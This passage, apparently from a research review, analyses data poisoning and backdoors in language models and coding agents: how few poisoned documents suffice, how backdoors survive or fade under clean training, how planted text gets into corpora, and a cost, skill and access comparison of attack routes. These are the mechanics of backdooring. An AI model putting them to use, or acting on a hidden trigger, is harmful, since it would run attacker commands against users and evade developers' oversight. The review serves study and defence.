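If that is right, the size of the corpus would make little difference. The public Pythia models, which the researchers used for other tests, were trained in batches of about two million tokens. If the batches here were the same size, the smallest corpus, with 6 billion tokens, would have about 2,900 batches, and the largest would have about 124,000. If 250 documents were scattered at random through the smallest corpus, some batches would get two, and about 240 would get at least one. In the largest corpus, nearly all 250 would land in separate batches. The model would therefore take almost the same number of poisoned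 steps in both cases, although one corpus is 43 times the size of the other.

In the smallest corpus, a poisoned document would appear about once every 11 batches, and in the largest about once every 500. The near-constant result therefore also depends on the model losing very little of the poison's effect across about 500 batches of clean text.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer a mathematical reason why dilution may protect networks less than expected. They analysed a single artificial neuron and calculated how strong a trigger has to be as poison becomes rarer:

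- strength ∝ (poison rate)^(−1/2) if the neuron can't learn new features of the data
- strength ∝ (poison rate)^(−1/4) if it can

When the poison rate falls by a factor of 100, the trigger has to be ten times as strong in the first case but only about three times as strong in the second. Modern networks do learn features, so they should be easier to poison at low rates than simpler theories predict. But the calculation assumes unlimited training data, so it doesn't include a document count, and its result still depends on the poison rate. It is compatible with Souly and colleagues' finding but doesn't explain why the number of poisoned documents needed should stay constant.

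The percentage of poisoned text seems to matter for general damage to a model. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text and found that this decline followed a power law in the poison rate. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything would still have to plant more text as the corpus grows.

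### Switching from English to German

The idea about gradient steps came from a second set of experiments, on a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights. Pythia's developers published saved versions from throughout its training, so Souly and colleagues could resume from the halfway point instead of training from scratch. They used a different payload, which made the model switch from English to German after the trigger. This is more demanding than gibberish because the output still has to make sense, and it also gives a true attack success rate.

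The researchers varied both the number of poisoned examples in each poisoned batch and how often such batches appeared, for overall poison rates between 0.1% and 5%. The success rate again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. But when they put more poisoned examples in each poisoned batch, the attack required more poisoned examples in total and only slightly fewer training steps, as one would expect if steps matter more than examples.

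The number of steps can't be the only factor, though. Four batches made up entirely of poison were enough for a high success rate. They held 4,096 examples, about 16 times the 250 in the main experiment. This isn't a realistic attack, because an outside poisoner could hardly fill a whole batch, but it means the German backdoor provides no independent support for the figure of 250.

The amount of clean text the model had already trained on also made little difference. Souly and colleagues poisoned versions of Pythia saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches, from a quarter of the way through pretraining to near its end, and all three learned the backdoor after about four poisoned batches.

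The researchers also tried phrases that resembled the trigger. The model sometimes switched to German after these, although it behaved normally on ordinary text.

### What later clean training erases

A backdoor learned early in pretraining works in the finished model only if it lasts through the rest of training. Souly and colleagues continued training the poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the attack success rate slowly fell. How quickly it fell depended on how they had arranged the poison, but they compared only three arrangements and drew no conclusion about the cause.

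In a related test, the model trained on five fully poisoned batches and then on clean ones. The backdoor's success rate fell quickly at first and more slowly later. The model also soon stopped reacting to phrases that merely resembled the trigger, which made the weakened backdoor harder to find by accident. On eight standard benchmarks, the poisoned model scored within one percentage point of the original.

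This decay makes it risky to extend the 250-document result to much larger corpora. In a corpus of ten trillion tokens, with batches of two million, the poisoned documents would be about 19,000 batches apart on average, many times the number that weakened the German backdoor. Developers of large models may use bigger batches, which would shorten the gap, and the German backdoor may fade faster than others. Even so, in a large enough corpus, the effect of each poisoned document could fade before the model trained on the next.

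Post-training may remove more. Souly and colleagues simulated it by training their poisoned models to answer German questions in English. About 2,000 examples reduced the Pythia backdoor's success rate to near zero, and 100 reduced that of a similar backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to below 30%. But this training directly opposed the payload, and a developer would have to know about the backdoor to design it that way.

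Other results suggest that ordinary post-training mainly removes backdoors whose behavior it trains against. Zhang and colleagues found that their gibberish backdoor survived it, while one that made models comply with harmful requests did not. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that a backdoor that suppressed refusals stopped working after clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Such training teaches models to refuse harmful requests. A backdoor that produces insecure code might survive more easily, as one did in the *Sleeper Agents* experiment.

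The effect of clean training may also depend on a model's size. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes poison that makes models favour one name over another, with no trigger. Before fine-tuning, the effect was about as strong in larger models as in smaller ones. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. These models are all small and the poison wasn't a backdoor, but the result shows that poison with a similar effect across model sizes after pretraining can have uneven effects after fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues tested their 72 models only before post-training, so they don't know how many of the backdoors would have survived it.

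### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's open model with eight billion weights, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. They mixed the poisoned examples with between 1,000 and 100,000 clean ones, and the success rate again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service, although it needed more examples.

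For a German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The researchers fitted a curve to these results:

success rate = (2 ÷ n)^(0.9^k)

Here n is the size of the dataset and k is the number of poisoned examples. Under the formula, reaching 80% takes about 32 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and 37 in a dataset of 100,000. These numbers are lower than the 50 to 90 in the experiment, so the curve is a better guide to the trend than to the exact number needed. That number grows with the dataset, but extremely slowly, which explains the word "near-constant". Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same data.

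The number of poisoned examples needed varied much more when the training itself changed. With the dataset fixed at 1,000 examples, backdooring GPT-3.5 Turbo took 20 to 90 poisoned examples, depending on the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. The order of the examples also mattered. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero.

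Later work supports the general pattern but gives different numbers. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion weights, which learned to make hidden tool calls. The percentage of poison again had no consistent effect. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced the backdoor, even when these were 49% of the data, and the backdoor became common only from about 1,000. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that a model with 7 billion weights needed fewer poisoned examples than one with 1.5 billion. In the two agent tasks that Boisvert and colleagues poisoned, the amount of poison needed was neither a fixed number of examples nor a fixed percentage of the data.

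The number of poisoned examples predicts success much better than their percentage does, but the number needed has to be measured again for each payload, model and training method.

### "Regardless of model size"

Popular accounts often leave out these conditions. In a short summary that shares the paper's title, Davies and Gal (2025), two of the researchers, wrote that 250 documents can produce a backdoor "regardless of model size or training data volume". The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models* also says the number holds regardless of model size. Both statements are accurate for the models in the experiment, but a reader could easily take them to cover any model and any backdoor.

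The biggest gap between this experiment and an attack on a coding model is the payload. Gibberish is about the easiest payload to learn, because almost any random output counts as a success, whereas insecure code has to fit each program. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the same pattern would hold for backdoors in code, which earlier research had found harder to create than gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes a similar point about backdoors that steal data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues got no successes from 250 documents when the payload was a command for an agent to run.

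The models were also small. Leading models now have more than a trillion weights, at least 77 times as many as the largest one in the experiment. The larger models in the experiment learned the backdoor from fewer documents than the smallest did, so greater size doesn't necessarily make a model safer.

Many downloadable coding models are no bigger than the ones Souly and colleagues trained, but were trained on far more text. The model behind BadSeek has 7.6 billion weights, and Alibaba trained its family of coding models on more than 5.5 trillion tokens, which is over 720 tokens per weight for a model of that size. Souly and colleagues never used more than about 40 tokens per weight. In a corpus of 5.5 trillion tokens, 250 of their documents would make up 0.0000076%, about 1/21 of the smallest share they tested. 250 documents might still be enough at that share, but the experiment can't show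 whether they are.

The figure of 250 also counts only documents that reached training, and an attacker would probably have to publish more. The AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* notes that almost anyone can put text on the public internet, but much of it never reaches training. Zhang and colleagues think that filters based on perplexity might catch gibberish in particular. If one planted page in ten got through, the attacker would need 2,500 pages. Anthropic argues that getting text into the corpus was always the main obstacle for attackers, because anyone who could guarantee that one page was included could simply make it longer.

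## Pretraining poison that reaches a command-line agent

The gibberish experiment stopped at the end of pretraining, before a developer would have turned the model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), by Hu and colleagues, all from Anthropic or its fellows programme, included that later training. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then trained the models into agents on clean data and tested whether the agents would produce an attacker's command.

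The agents worked on a command line, the text interface people use to copy files, install software and manage servers. The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's web page and runs it. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time, so the model only has to learn one fixed command.

### From web text to a working agent

Hu and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights from scratch, using the design of Alibaba's Qwen3. Each model learned from 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, a public collection of filtered web pages, with the poison scattered through it at random. Each then went through three stages of clean post-training:

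1. Supervised fine-tuning on about 150,000 examples, mostly command-line work and general questions, plus some safe answers to harmful requests.
2. Preference training on about 9,400 pairs of answers, which taught the model to favour the safer one.
3. Reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks that a program could mark.

They compared two kinds of trigger. The first was a rare string, which the attacker has to plant somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The second was any file path containing a particular company's name, which, like Mada's Linux kernel trigger, would come from the victims' ordinary work.

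Each trigger had about 1,000 test prompts, with file paths that did not appear in the poison. The backdoor worked almost equally well on these paths and on ones the model had seen in training, so the model had learned the general pattern.

Hu and colleagues counted a success whenever an answer contained the command, without running it. In a sample of these answers, another model judged that 98.5% of the commands triggered by the file path would have worked as written, and 93.7% of those triggered by the rare string.

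### One success in 32 attempts

The main results use a measure called Pass@32. The model answers each prompt 32 times, and the prompt counts as a success if at least one answer contains the command. The paper's appendix also gives the share of single answers that contained it. These are the averages of three training runs, with poison making up 0.1% of the corpus:

| Trigger | Weights | Pass@32 | Single attempts |
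|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 600 million | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| File path | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 600 million | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The single-attempt figures are the ones to compare with the attack success rates of fine-tuned models. The strongest backdoor here worked in about half of single attempts, while Mada's worked in all 613 triggered tests.

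Hu and colleagues chose Pass@32 because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. But 32 answers to one prompt are different from 32 encounters with different users. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in 32 is

1 − (1 − p)³²

For p = 1.8%, this gives 44%. The measured Pass@32 was only 10.5% because about nine prompts in ten never produced the command, and the successes were concentrated in the rest. If the rare string reached 32 agents working on 32 different tasks, the attacker's chance of at least one success would be closer to 44%. Pass@32 therefore understates the chance of success for an attacker with many potential victims, although it is higher than the risk in any single encounter.

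Results also varied widely between training runs. With the file-path trigger, Pass@32 for the model with 1.7 billion weights ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. *SilentCall* reports similar variation in fine-tuning. Whether a run near the threshold learned the backdoor depended on chance, and the usual measure of training progress didn't predict which runs would. An outside poisoner gets only one attempt at each model a developer trains, so they can't choose the best of several runs.

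The gap between the two triggers may partly reflect differences in the test prompts. The prompts for the rare string were routine jobs, such as checking files and logs, and excluded requests to download or install anything because these might set off the payload without the trigger. The prompts for the file paths were requests to set up a system, where downloading and running a script is a natural step. Testing the rare string on set-up requests would show how much of the gap comes from the trigger.

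### False triggers and ordinary ability

After post-training, the poisoned models never produced the command on a standard set of 300 command-line requests. On the rare-string prompts with the trigger removed or replaced, they produced it in at most 0.06% of answers. Clean models never produced it, with or without a trigger.

These tests are thorough for the rare string but less so for the file paths. The reported tests don't include the closest near miss, which would be the same set-up request with a different company's name in the path. If those requests also set off the backdoor, staff at other companies might discover it.

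The poison had no visible effect on ordinary ability. After pretraining, the poisoned models with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5% on five general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. After post-training, they got the first word of the command, usually the name of a program, right 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean model. The whole command matched the reference answer 11.5% of the time, compared with 11.9%. With only 300 test requests, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

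The low scores for whole commands also suggest that these were weak agents, although a command can be correct without matching the reference. They answered each request in one turn, while a current coding agent may take hundreds of steps and check its own work. More steps would give the backdoor more chances to act, but also give the agent or a monitor more chances to notice something wrong.

### Why clean training did not remove the backdoor

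With the file-path trigger, the largest model's Pass@32 rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning on clean data. It then barely changed, at 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. With the rare string as the trigger, Pass@32 after the same four stages was 0.4%, 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%.

The early rise probably happened because a pretrained model doesn't yet know how to act as an agent. Supervised fine-tuning taught it to answer requests with commands, which also let it act on the association it had learned in pretraining. Testing only the pretrained model would have missed most of the danger.

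The gibberish backdoor that Zhang and colleagues tested also survived post-training. So did poison that made a model repeat its private instructions or favour one product or claim over another. Their backdoor for harmful requests did not survive, although its trigger still disrupted the model's answers.

That failure, like the one in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, involved a payload that safety training discourages. Hu and colleagues used clean data to train their models to refuse harmful requests and write useful commands, but apparently not to be wary of running scripts from unfamiliar websites. Their result shows that a backdoor can survive training that doesn't discourage its payload. A developer who doesn't know the trigger might still weaken this backdoor by training the agent to avoid running any script from an unfamiliar website, but nobody has tested that in this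 setting.

Commercial post-training is also much larger than this experiment's. The Qwen Team built about 800,000 programming tasks for one coding model, while the experiment's reinforcement learning used 200. Hu and colleagues add that the effect of mid-training on the poison is unknown.

### From 100 million poisoned tokens to 500,000

A poison rate of 0.1% sounds small, but it is a lot of text:

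0.1% × 100 billion = 100 million tokens

The lowest rate tested in the same corpus was 200 times smaller:

0.0005% × 100 billion = 500,000 tokens

That is close to the 420,000 poisoned tokens that Souly and colleagues used to make models produce gibberish. Hu and colleagues tested the lower rates on the model with 4 billion weights, using the rare string and one training run per rate.

| Poison rate | Poisoned tokens | Pass@32 | Single attempts |
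|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 million | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% | 10 million | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 500,000 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

At the lowest rate, about one answer in 1,400 contained the command. None did when the researchers removed the trigger, so the poison had some effect. If 10,000 such agents read the planted string, about seven would produce the command. That would be nearly useless against a particular company, but might satisfy an attacker who didn't care who the victims were. The attack succeeded slightly more often at 0.0005% than at 0.01%, but this is probably chance, since the two results amount to 14 and 8 prompts out of 1,000.

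The paper's abstract combines results from two backdoors in one sentence, which makes them easy to mistake for one. The largest model reached roughly 92% at a poisoning rate of 0.1% with the file-path trigger, and stayed above zero at 0.0005% with the rare string. The largest model's only other test with the file-path trigger used 250 documents and had no successes, so it is unclear how quickly this stronger backdoor weakens as the poison is reduced.

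None of the five tests with 250 documents, which covered all three model sizes, produced a success. This doesn't directly contradict the gibberish experiment, which used longer documents. The lowest rate in the table corresponds to 2,500 documents of about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them would contain only 50,000 tokens, about an eighth as many as Souly and colleagues' 250. The 2,500 documents are a fairer comparison by length. With a similar amount of text, Souly and colleagues' models reliably produced gibberish, while this model hardly ever produced the command.

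The design of the documents mattered too, since a different design cut the largest model's Pass@32 with the file-path trigger from 92.7% to 3.2%.

### What a single corpus size cannot show

Every model in the main experiment and the low-rate tests above trained on 100 billion tokens, so the number of poisoned tokens and their share of the corpus always changed together. As in Zhang and colleagues' study, the results can't show which of the two determines success.

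In a larger corpus of ten trillion tokens, an attacker would need ten billion poisoned tokens if success depends on keeping their share at 0.1%, but 100 million might still be enough if it depends on their number.

The finding that larger models were easier to backdoor is also harder to interpret because all the models were trained on the same amount of text. The smallest model was trained on about 167 tokens per weight, and the largest on 25. Developers normally train larger models on more text, so the experiment increased model size without the usual increase in clean data.

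Hu and colleagues did train some models on corpora scaled to their size, with one run each. These are the results with 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string:

| Weights | Tokens in the corpus | Poison rate | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 15 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

Neither the number of poisoned documents nor their share explains this pattern. The middle model did better than all three main runs at its size, which had about ten times as many poisoned documents and scored between 0.3% and 9.4%. Random variation between runs is probably large enough to hide any effect of corpus size.

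Hu and colleagues expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable, because the attack's success rose with model size and showed no sign of levelling off. But in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, larger models lost more of the poison's effect during clean fine-tuning. That poison had no trigger, so both results can be right. They give little basis for predicting how a model with a trillion weights would respond.

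### Getting into the corpus

Hu and colleagues added their documents to FineWeb after its makers had filtered it, so their results show the effect of poison already in the corpus. An outside poisoner would first have to get the documents into the corpus.

In July 2026, Graf and colleagues published a method called HALFLIFE for estimating the chance of this. They considered an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites and multiplied three probabilities:

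- 3.4% of web pages had a comment section, in a sample of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl.
- 71.9% of planted comments remained when software extracted the page's text.
- 5.5% of the pages with those comments passed the filters.

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

They tested this on stored copies of pages, replacing real comments with poisoned ones, and put nothing on live sites. The filters came from the open process behind Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, and check for problems such as odd formatting, the wrong language and poor writing. Pages with the original comments passed only 7.2% of the time, so most rejections were due to the pages themselves rather than the poison.

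At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the corpus. Most would have no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments. Software could do this, and Graf and colleagues consider it feasible.

The number needed is much higher for a backdoor like Hu and colleagues'. Supplying 100 million tokens of poison would take 500,000 documents of about 200 tokens each, which means about 370 million pages and 12.6 million comments. The comments tested averaged only 37.5 words, so documents of 200 tokens might pass the filters at a different rate.

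The estimate probably overstates what an attacker could do. It counts every page where the researchers detected comments, but in a larger sample fewer than a quarter of such pages let visitors post without an account. It also doesn't account for moderators and spam filters, which might delete the attacker's comments before a crawler arrives.

Developers' filters differ too. *Olmo 3* (Team Olmo, 2025) describes a pipeline that starts with 252.6 billion web documents and includes three deduplication steps, which reduced 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. One step looks for repeated passages within pages, while HALFLIFE's duplicate check compares whole documents, so an attacker who reused the same text might lose more of it than the estimate suggests. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a process in which language models also score every document for factual accuracy, safety and other qualities.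 Nobody has published an inclusion rate for that process.

Graf and colleagues also found that when a model rewrote web pages, as in the Qwen Team's work, gibberish survived in only 1.2% of documents, a trigger string in 6.7%, and ordinary claims that one product was better than another in 65.3%. The gibberish backdoor would therefore probably fail against a developer who rewrites every page. The researchers didn't test whether a command and its web address would survive.

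HALFLIFE also gives evidence against buying adverts as a way to plant text. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl's stored pages and found no text adverts in them.

### Evidence from the real web

Opponents of AI already run tools that feed crawlers useless or false text, so these estimates can be checked against real cases. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 564 different documents from three such sources in Common Crawl's archives for the first half of 2026. It also found 36 pages from one of the tools in two earlier crawls used to build FineWeb, the collection used in the agent experiment. One of those 36 pages was in FineWeb. That is 2.8%, close to the 3.0% of archived pages from that tool that passed a copy of FineWeb's filters.

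Their results on code are more worrying for a coding model. They took the output of a tool designed to write faulty programs and ran it through the filters used for the training data of StarCoder2, an open coding model. The filters, which check a program's form but not whether it works correctly, kept 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Human reviewers found errors in about two-thirds of a sample of the tool's programs.

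This test assumes that somebody has already put the code in a public repository, and the tool's output contains errors, not backdoors. But it suggests that an inclusion rate based on web comments could greatly underestimate the risk to coding models, which get much of their training from repositories.

An attacker could still struggle to poison enough of the data. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues argued that an attacker could poison 0.1% of a corpus, because well-timed edits could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia, enough to poison 0.27% of the training data for an earlier OLMo model. Graf and colleagues report that Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Olmo 3's corpus. The same edits would affect about 0.004% of those documents, far less than the 0.1% in the agent experiment's main results.

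### What the original publisher can skip

The original publisher of a corpus can add documents after filtering, as Hu and colleagues did, so all of them reach training. It needs 500,000 documents to reach the main experiment's level of poison, rather than millions of comments on other people's websites. It also knows the size of the corpus and can adjust the amount of poison to it.

The publisher also controls post-training. Hu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew nothing about how the developer would turn the model into an agent. A publisher knows exactly what that training will contain, can leave out anything that would counteract the payload, and can test for the backdoor after each stage. A publisher willing to pay for two training runs can release the better model if one run gives 24% and the other 84%.

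People who supply ready-made training data have some of the same advantages. Hu and colleagues, like many developers, used a public collection that others had gathered and filtered. Someone who altered such a collection after filtering would avoid the losses that HALFLIFE measures and could reach several developers at once, but could not control how those developers trained their models.

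## Which route is cheapest and needs least skill

Researchers have reported the cost of these backdoors in dollars, GPU-hours, API fees or numbers of documents, and they used several kinds of chip. Pricing all the computing at late-2026 rental rates makes the routes comparable. Labour is harder to price because most of them mentioned it only briefly.

### The price of a GPU-hour

The Nvidia H100, a common chip for training language models, rented for about $2.95 an hour in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives a weighted average of $2.82 across many cloud companies. In mid-October the median advertised rate was $3.53, compared with $2.74 in an index of actual transactions, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74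 an Hour* (2026). Individual offers vary much more, from $1.49 to $6.98 in IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), which the company updated that month.

A round $3 is a reasonable middle figure. At the ends of that range, computing would cost about half as much or a little over twice as much, but the main comparison would hold because pretraining uses thousands of times as much computing as the other routes.

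Some of the experiments used other chips. The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100 and mainly adds memory, but it rented for $6.88 in late November, after rising 14.7% in a week. H100 rental prices have fallen since the second half of 2023, when SemiAnalysis's index stood at $6.62. Anthropic published the *Sleeper Agents* experiment shortly afterward, and the same training would have cost more than twice as much at that price.

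### Fine-tunes and edits

Shankar retrained BadSeek's first layer in half an hour on an A6000. Half an hour on an H100, which is faster, costs about $1.50, so that is a safe upper estimate for the retraining. Shankar took the public demo offline about a month later because of its running costs, so hosting the demo probably cost more than making the backdoor.

At $3 an hour, the 14 minutes Mada needed to fine-tune Granite would cost 70 cents, and the whole $30 would pay for ten hours. ProjectDiscovery's budget of under $50 would pay for up to 17 hours at that rate. ThreatCluster reports a limit of $100 for Paxton-Fear's fine-tune, which would pay for 33 hours, although the work took about one hour.

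Dabholkar and colleagues reported the API fees for the edits made by AI agents, but not the cost of the server. Adding $3 an hour for the server brings each completed edit of a screening model to between $13 and $35. That is far more than 70 cents, but almost any attacker could afford it.

### The cost of pretraining

During training, each weight takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust the weights. This gives a standard estimate:

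operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

For the largest models in the agent experiment and the 250-document experiment, the totals are

6 × 4 billion × 100 billion = 2.4 × 10²¹

6 × 13 billion × 260 billion ≈ 2.0 × 10²²

If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of its rated maximum, the first model takes roughly 1,700 GPU-hours and the second 14,000.

The times recorded by Hu and colleagues provide a check on this estimate. Their model with 4 billion weights took 4.5 days on 16 H200s, or 1,728 GPU-hours. The model with 1.7 billion weights took 710 GPU-hours, compared with the formula's 708. The smallest took 422 instead of the predicted 250, probably because a small model leaves more of the chip idle.

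| Work | GPU-hours | Cost at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Granite (8 billion weights) | 0.23 | $0.70 |
| Retraining BadSeek's first layer | 0.5 | $1.50 |
| Agent's edit of a screening model | 1–2.4 | $13–35, with API fees |
| Pretraining 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens | 1,700 | $5,000 |
| Pretraining 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens | 14,000 | $42,000 |
| Training 7.6 billion weights on 5.5 trillion tokens | 174,000 | $520,000 |

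The last row approximates the coding stage of the model behind BadSeek. Alibaba had to finish that stage before Shankar could alter the model for $1.50. All the pretraining figures assume rented H100s. At the H200's current price, the 1,728 hours would cost about $11,900 instead of $5,200. The table leaves out storage, failed runs, data preparation and any premium for renting many connected chips at once.

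Nearly all of the difference comes from the number of training tokens. If Mada's 2,500 examples averaged 1,000 tokens each, Granite was trained on 2.5 million tokens in one pass. Hu and colleagues' models were trained on 40,000 times as many.

### What the publisher has already paid for

A company that trains a coding model to sell or give away spends the $520,000 with or without a backdoor, so poisoning the corpus adds only the cost of the poison. The strongest backdoor in the agent experiment needed 100 million tokens of poison. Generating them with a commercial model, at an assumed $15 per million tokens, would cost $1,500, about 0.3% of the training bill. The gibberish that Souly and colleagues used costs practically nothing, because a short program can produce random tokens.

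This makes pretraining poison look like a bargain for the publisher, but only if it works the first time. With the file-path trigger, Hu and colleagues' three runs at 1.7 billion weights had Pass@32 scores of 24%, 48% and 84%. Suppose that a publisher wants at least 80% and that each run has a probability q of reaching it. If the publisher repeats the whole run until one succeeds,

expected extra cost = (1 ÷ q − 1) × cost of one run

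If q is one in three, the publisher should expect two extra runs. These would cost about $4,300 for the small model and over $1 million for the 5.5-trillion-token run. Three runs are far too few to establish q, and larger models may vary less. Even so, a small marginal cost can become very large when the only remedy is to start again.

The publisher also has to wait to find out whether the poison worked. In the agent experiment, most of the backdoor's strength appeared only after supervised fine-tuning, so a publisher who tested the model at the end of pretraining could have abandoned poison that was going to work.

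A cheaper way to rehearse is to resume training from a saved version of a model, as Souly and colleagues did with Pythia. Training that model's 6.9 billion weights for 100 steps of about two million tokens each would take under six GPU-hours, or $17. Tracking the backdoor through another 1,700 steps of clean training would cost about $290. But a rehearsal can't remove the variation between full runs, and it may not predict the effects of post-training.

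Repeating post-training costs much less than repeating pretraining. For Hu and colleagues' largest model, all three post-training stages took about 101 GPU-hours, or $300, in total, while pretraining cost $5,200. A publisher whose pretraining poison failed would therefore be more likely to add the backdoor by fine-tuning than to pretrain again, in which case it might as well have fine-tuned from the start.

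Research budgets are a poor guide to either figure because they paid for comparisons between model sizes, triggers and amounts of poison. An attacker can read the results without repeating the experiments. By the same formula, the 72 models in the 250-document experiment took about 175,000 GPU-hours, worth $525,000. Pretraining the 36 models in the agent experiment's main comparison took about 34,000 GPU-hours, worth $103,000.

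### Labour and very large models

For the cheapest backdoors, the attacker's time is worth far more than the computing. If that time is worth $100 an hour, Mada's afternoon of work was worth about $400, over ten times the computing bill. Shankar trained BadSeek over a weekend, and if that took 16 hours of work, the labour was worth $1,600, roughly a thousand times the cost of the GPU time.

BadSeek therefore cost less in computing than Mada's five fine-tunes but took more labour, though the comparison isn't entirely fair because Shankar's weekend included devising the method. Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* gives another estimate, for a small team, that falls between the two.

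For very large models, computing costs more than labour. The three large models in the public challenge run by Jane Street, a trading firm, had 671 billion weights each. According to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, a contestant's account, the organisers "apparently" spent 20,000 GPU-hours training them. At $3 an hour, that is $60,000, or $20,000 for each model. Pretraining a model with 13 billion weights from scratch takes fewer than 20,000 GPU-hours.

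The figure is second-hand and may include many failed attempts. Even so, a model with 671 billion weights is too large for the single GPU that Mada used. At one byte per weight, it fills 671 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes that eight 80-gigabyte H100s can hold. A $30 fine-tune is a realistic threat to models that a company can run on one machine, but nobody has shown that it works on open models with hundreds of billions of weights.

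### The routes side by side

In the table below, "money" excludes labour, and "people" is the smallest number of people who could do the work. An outside poisoner appears twice because planted text can reach either the pretraining corpus or a developer's fine-tuning data.

| Route and actor | Money | Time | Data | Skill | Access | People | Reliability on code | Durability under later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
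| Fine-tune, re-uploader | $1–100 for small models | An hour to a day | Usually thousands of examples | Proficient | Released weights | One | 100% for a fixed line; 88–92% for insecure code | Often survives clean fine-tuning |
| Fine-tune, original publisher | Near zero if added to planned post-training | Hours to days | As above | Proficient | Post-training data or weights | One, if nobody reviews the work | As above | As above |
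| Weight edit, re-uploader | $1.50–35 | Hours to a weekend | 73 prompt pairs, or about 100 images | Expert to invent, proficient to repeat | Released weights | One | BadSeek adds a fixed line, rate unknown; no calculated edit yet writes insecure code | Good on simple classification; unknown on code |
| Weight edit, original publisher | As above | As above | As above | As above | Finished weights | One, if nobody reviews the work | As above | As above |
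| Pretraining poison, original publisher | Up to $1,500 for text; $5,000–520,000 for each repeated run | Days to months | 500,000 documents for the strongest result | Proficient to add, expert to predict the result | Corpus | One, if nobody reviews the work | 51% of single attempts for a fixed command; insecure code untested | Survived a small post-training; clean pretraining can weaken it |
| Pretraining poison, outside poisoner | Text plus the unknown cost of posting it | Months, mostly waiting | Many more documents than reach the corpus | Proficient | Public websites or repositories | One | As above at best | As above |
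| Poisoned fine-tuning data, outside poisoner | Little | Weeks to months, mostly waiting | About 80–450 examples that reach training | Proficient | A source the developer collects from | One | 76–86% for malicious code with 81 examples | Often survives clean fine-tuning |

Fine-tuning has its clearest advantage in the column on code, because it is the only route with a measured success rate for code that has to vary from one program to the next. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their work leaves open whether poisoning pretraining data could make an agent add subtle flaws suited to each codebase it edits.

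The entries in the durability column are harder to compare because the backdoors face different amounts of later training. Pretraining poison has to survive all the training the developer does afterwards, while a fine-tune or edit to the finished model only has to survive training by its users, many of whom do none. Nobody has put the same backdoor into the same model by all three routes and then applied the same clean training.

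### Skills that tools and agents now supply

Free software handles the mechanics of fine-tuning. Weight editing used to require much more skill, because someone had to understand the model well enough to choose which weights to change.

An agent can now supply much of that understanding. Dabholkar and colleagues' agents couldn't look up papers on backdoors, so they had to rely on their training and their own measurements. In each completed edit of a screening model, the agent ran the model between about 2,200 and 3,600 times. It used 64% to 90% of those runs to test the edit and repair damage to the model's ordinary work, a tedious step that an inexperienced attacker would probably skip.

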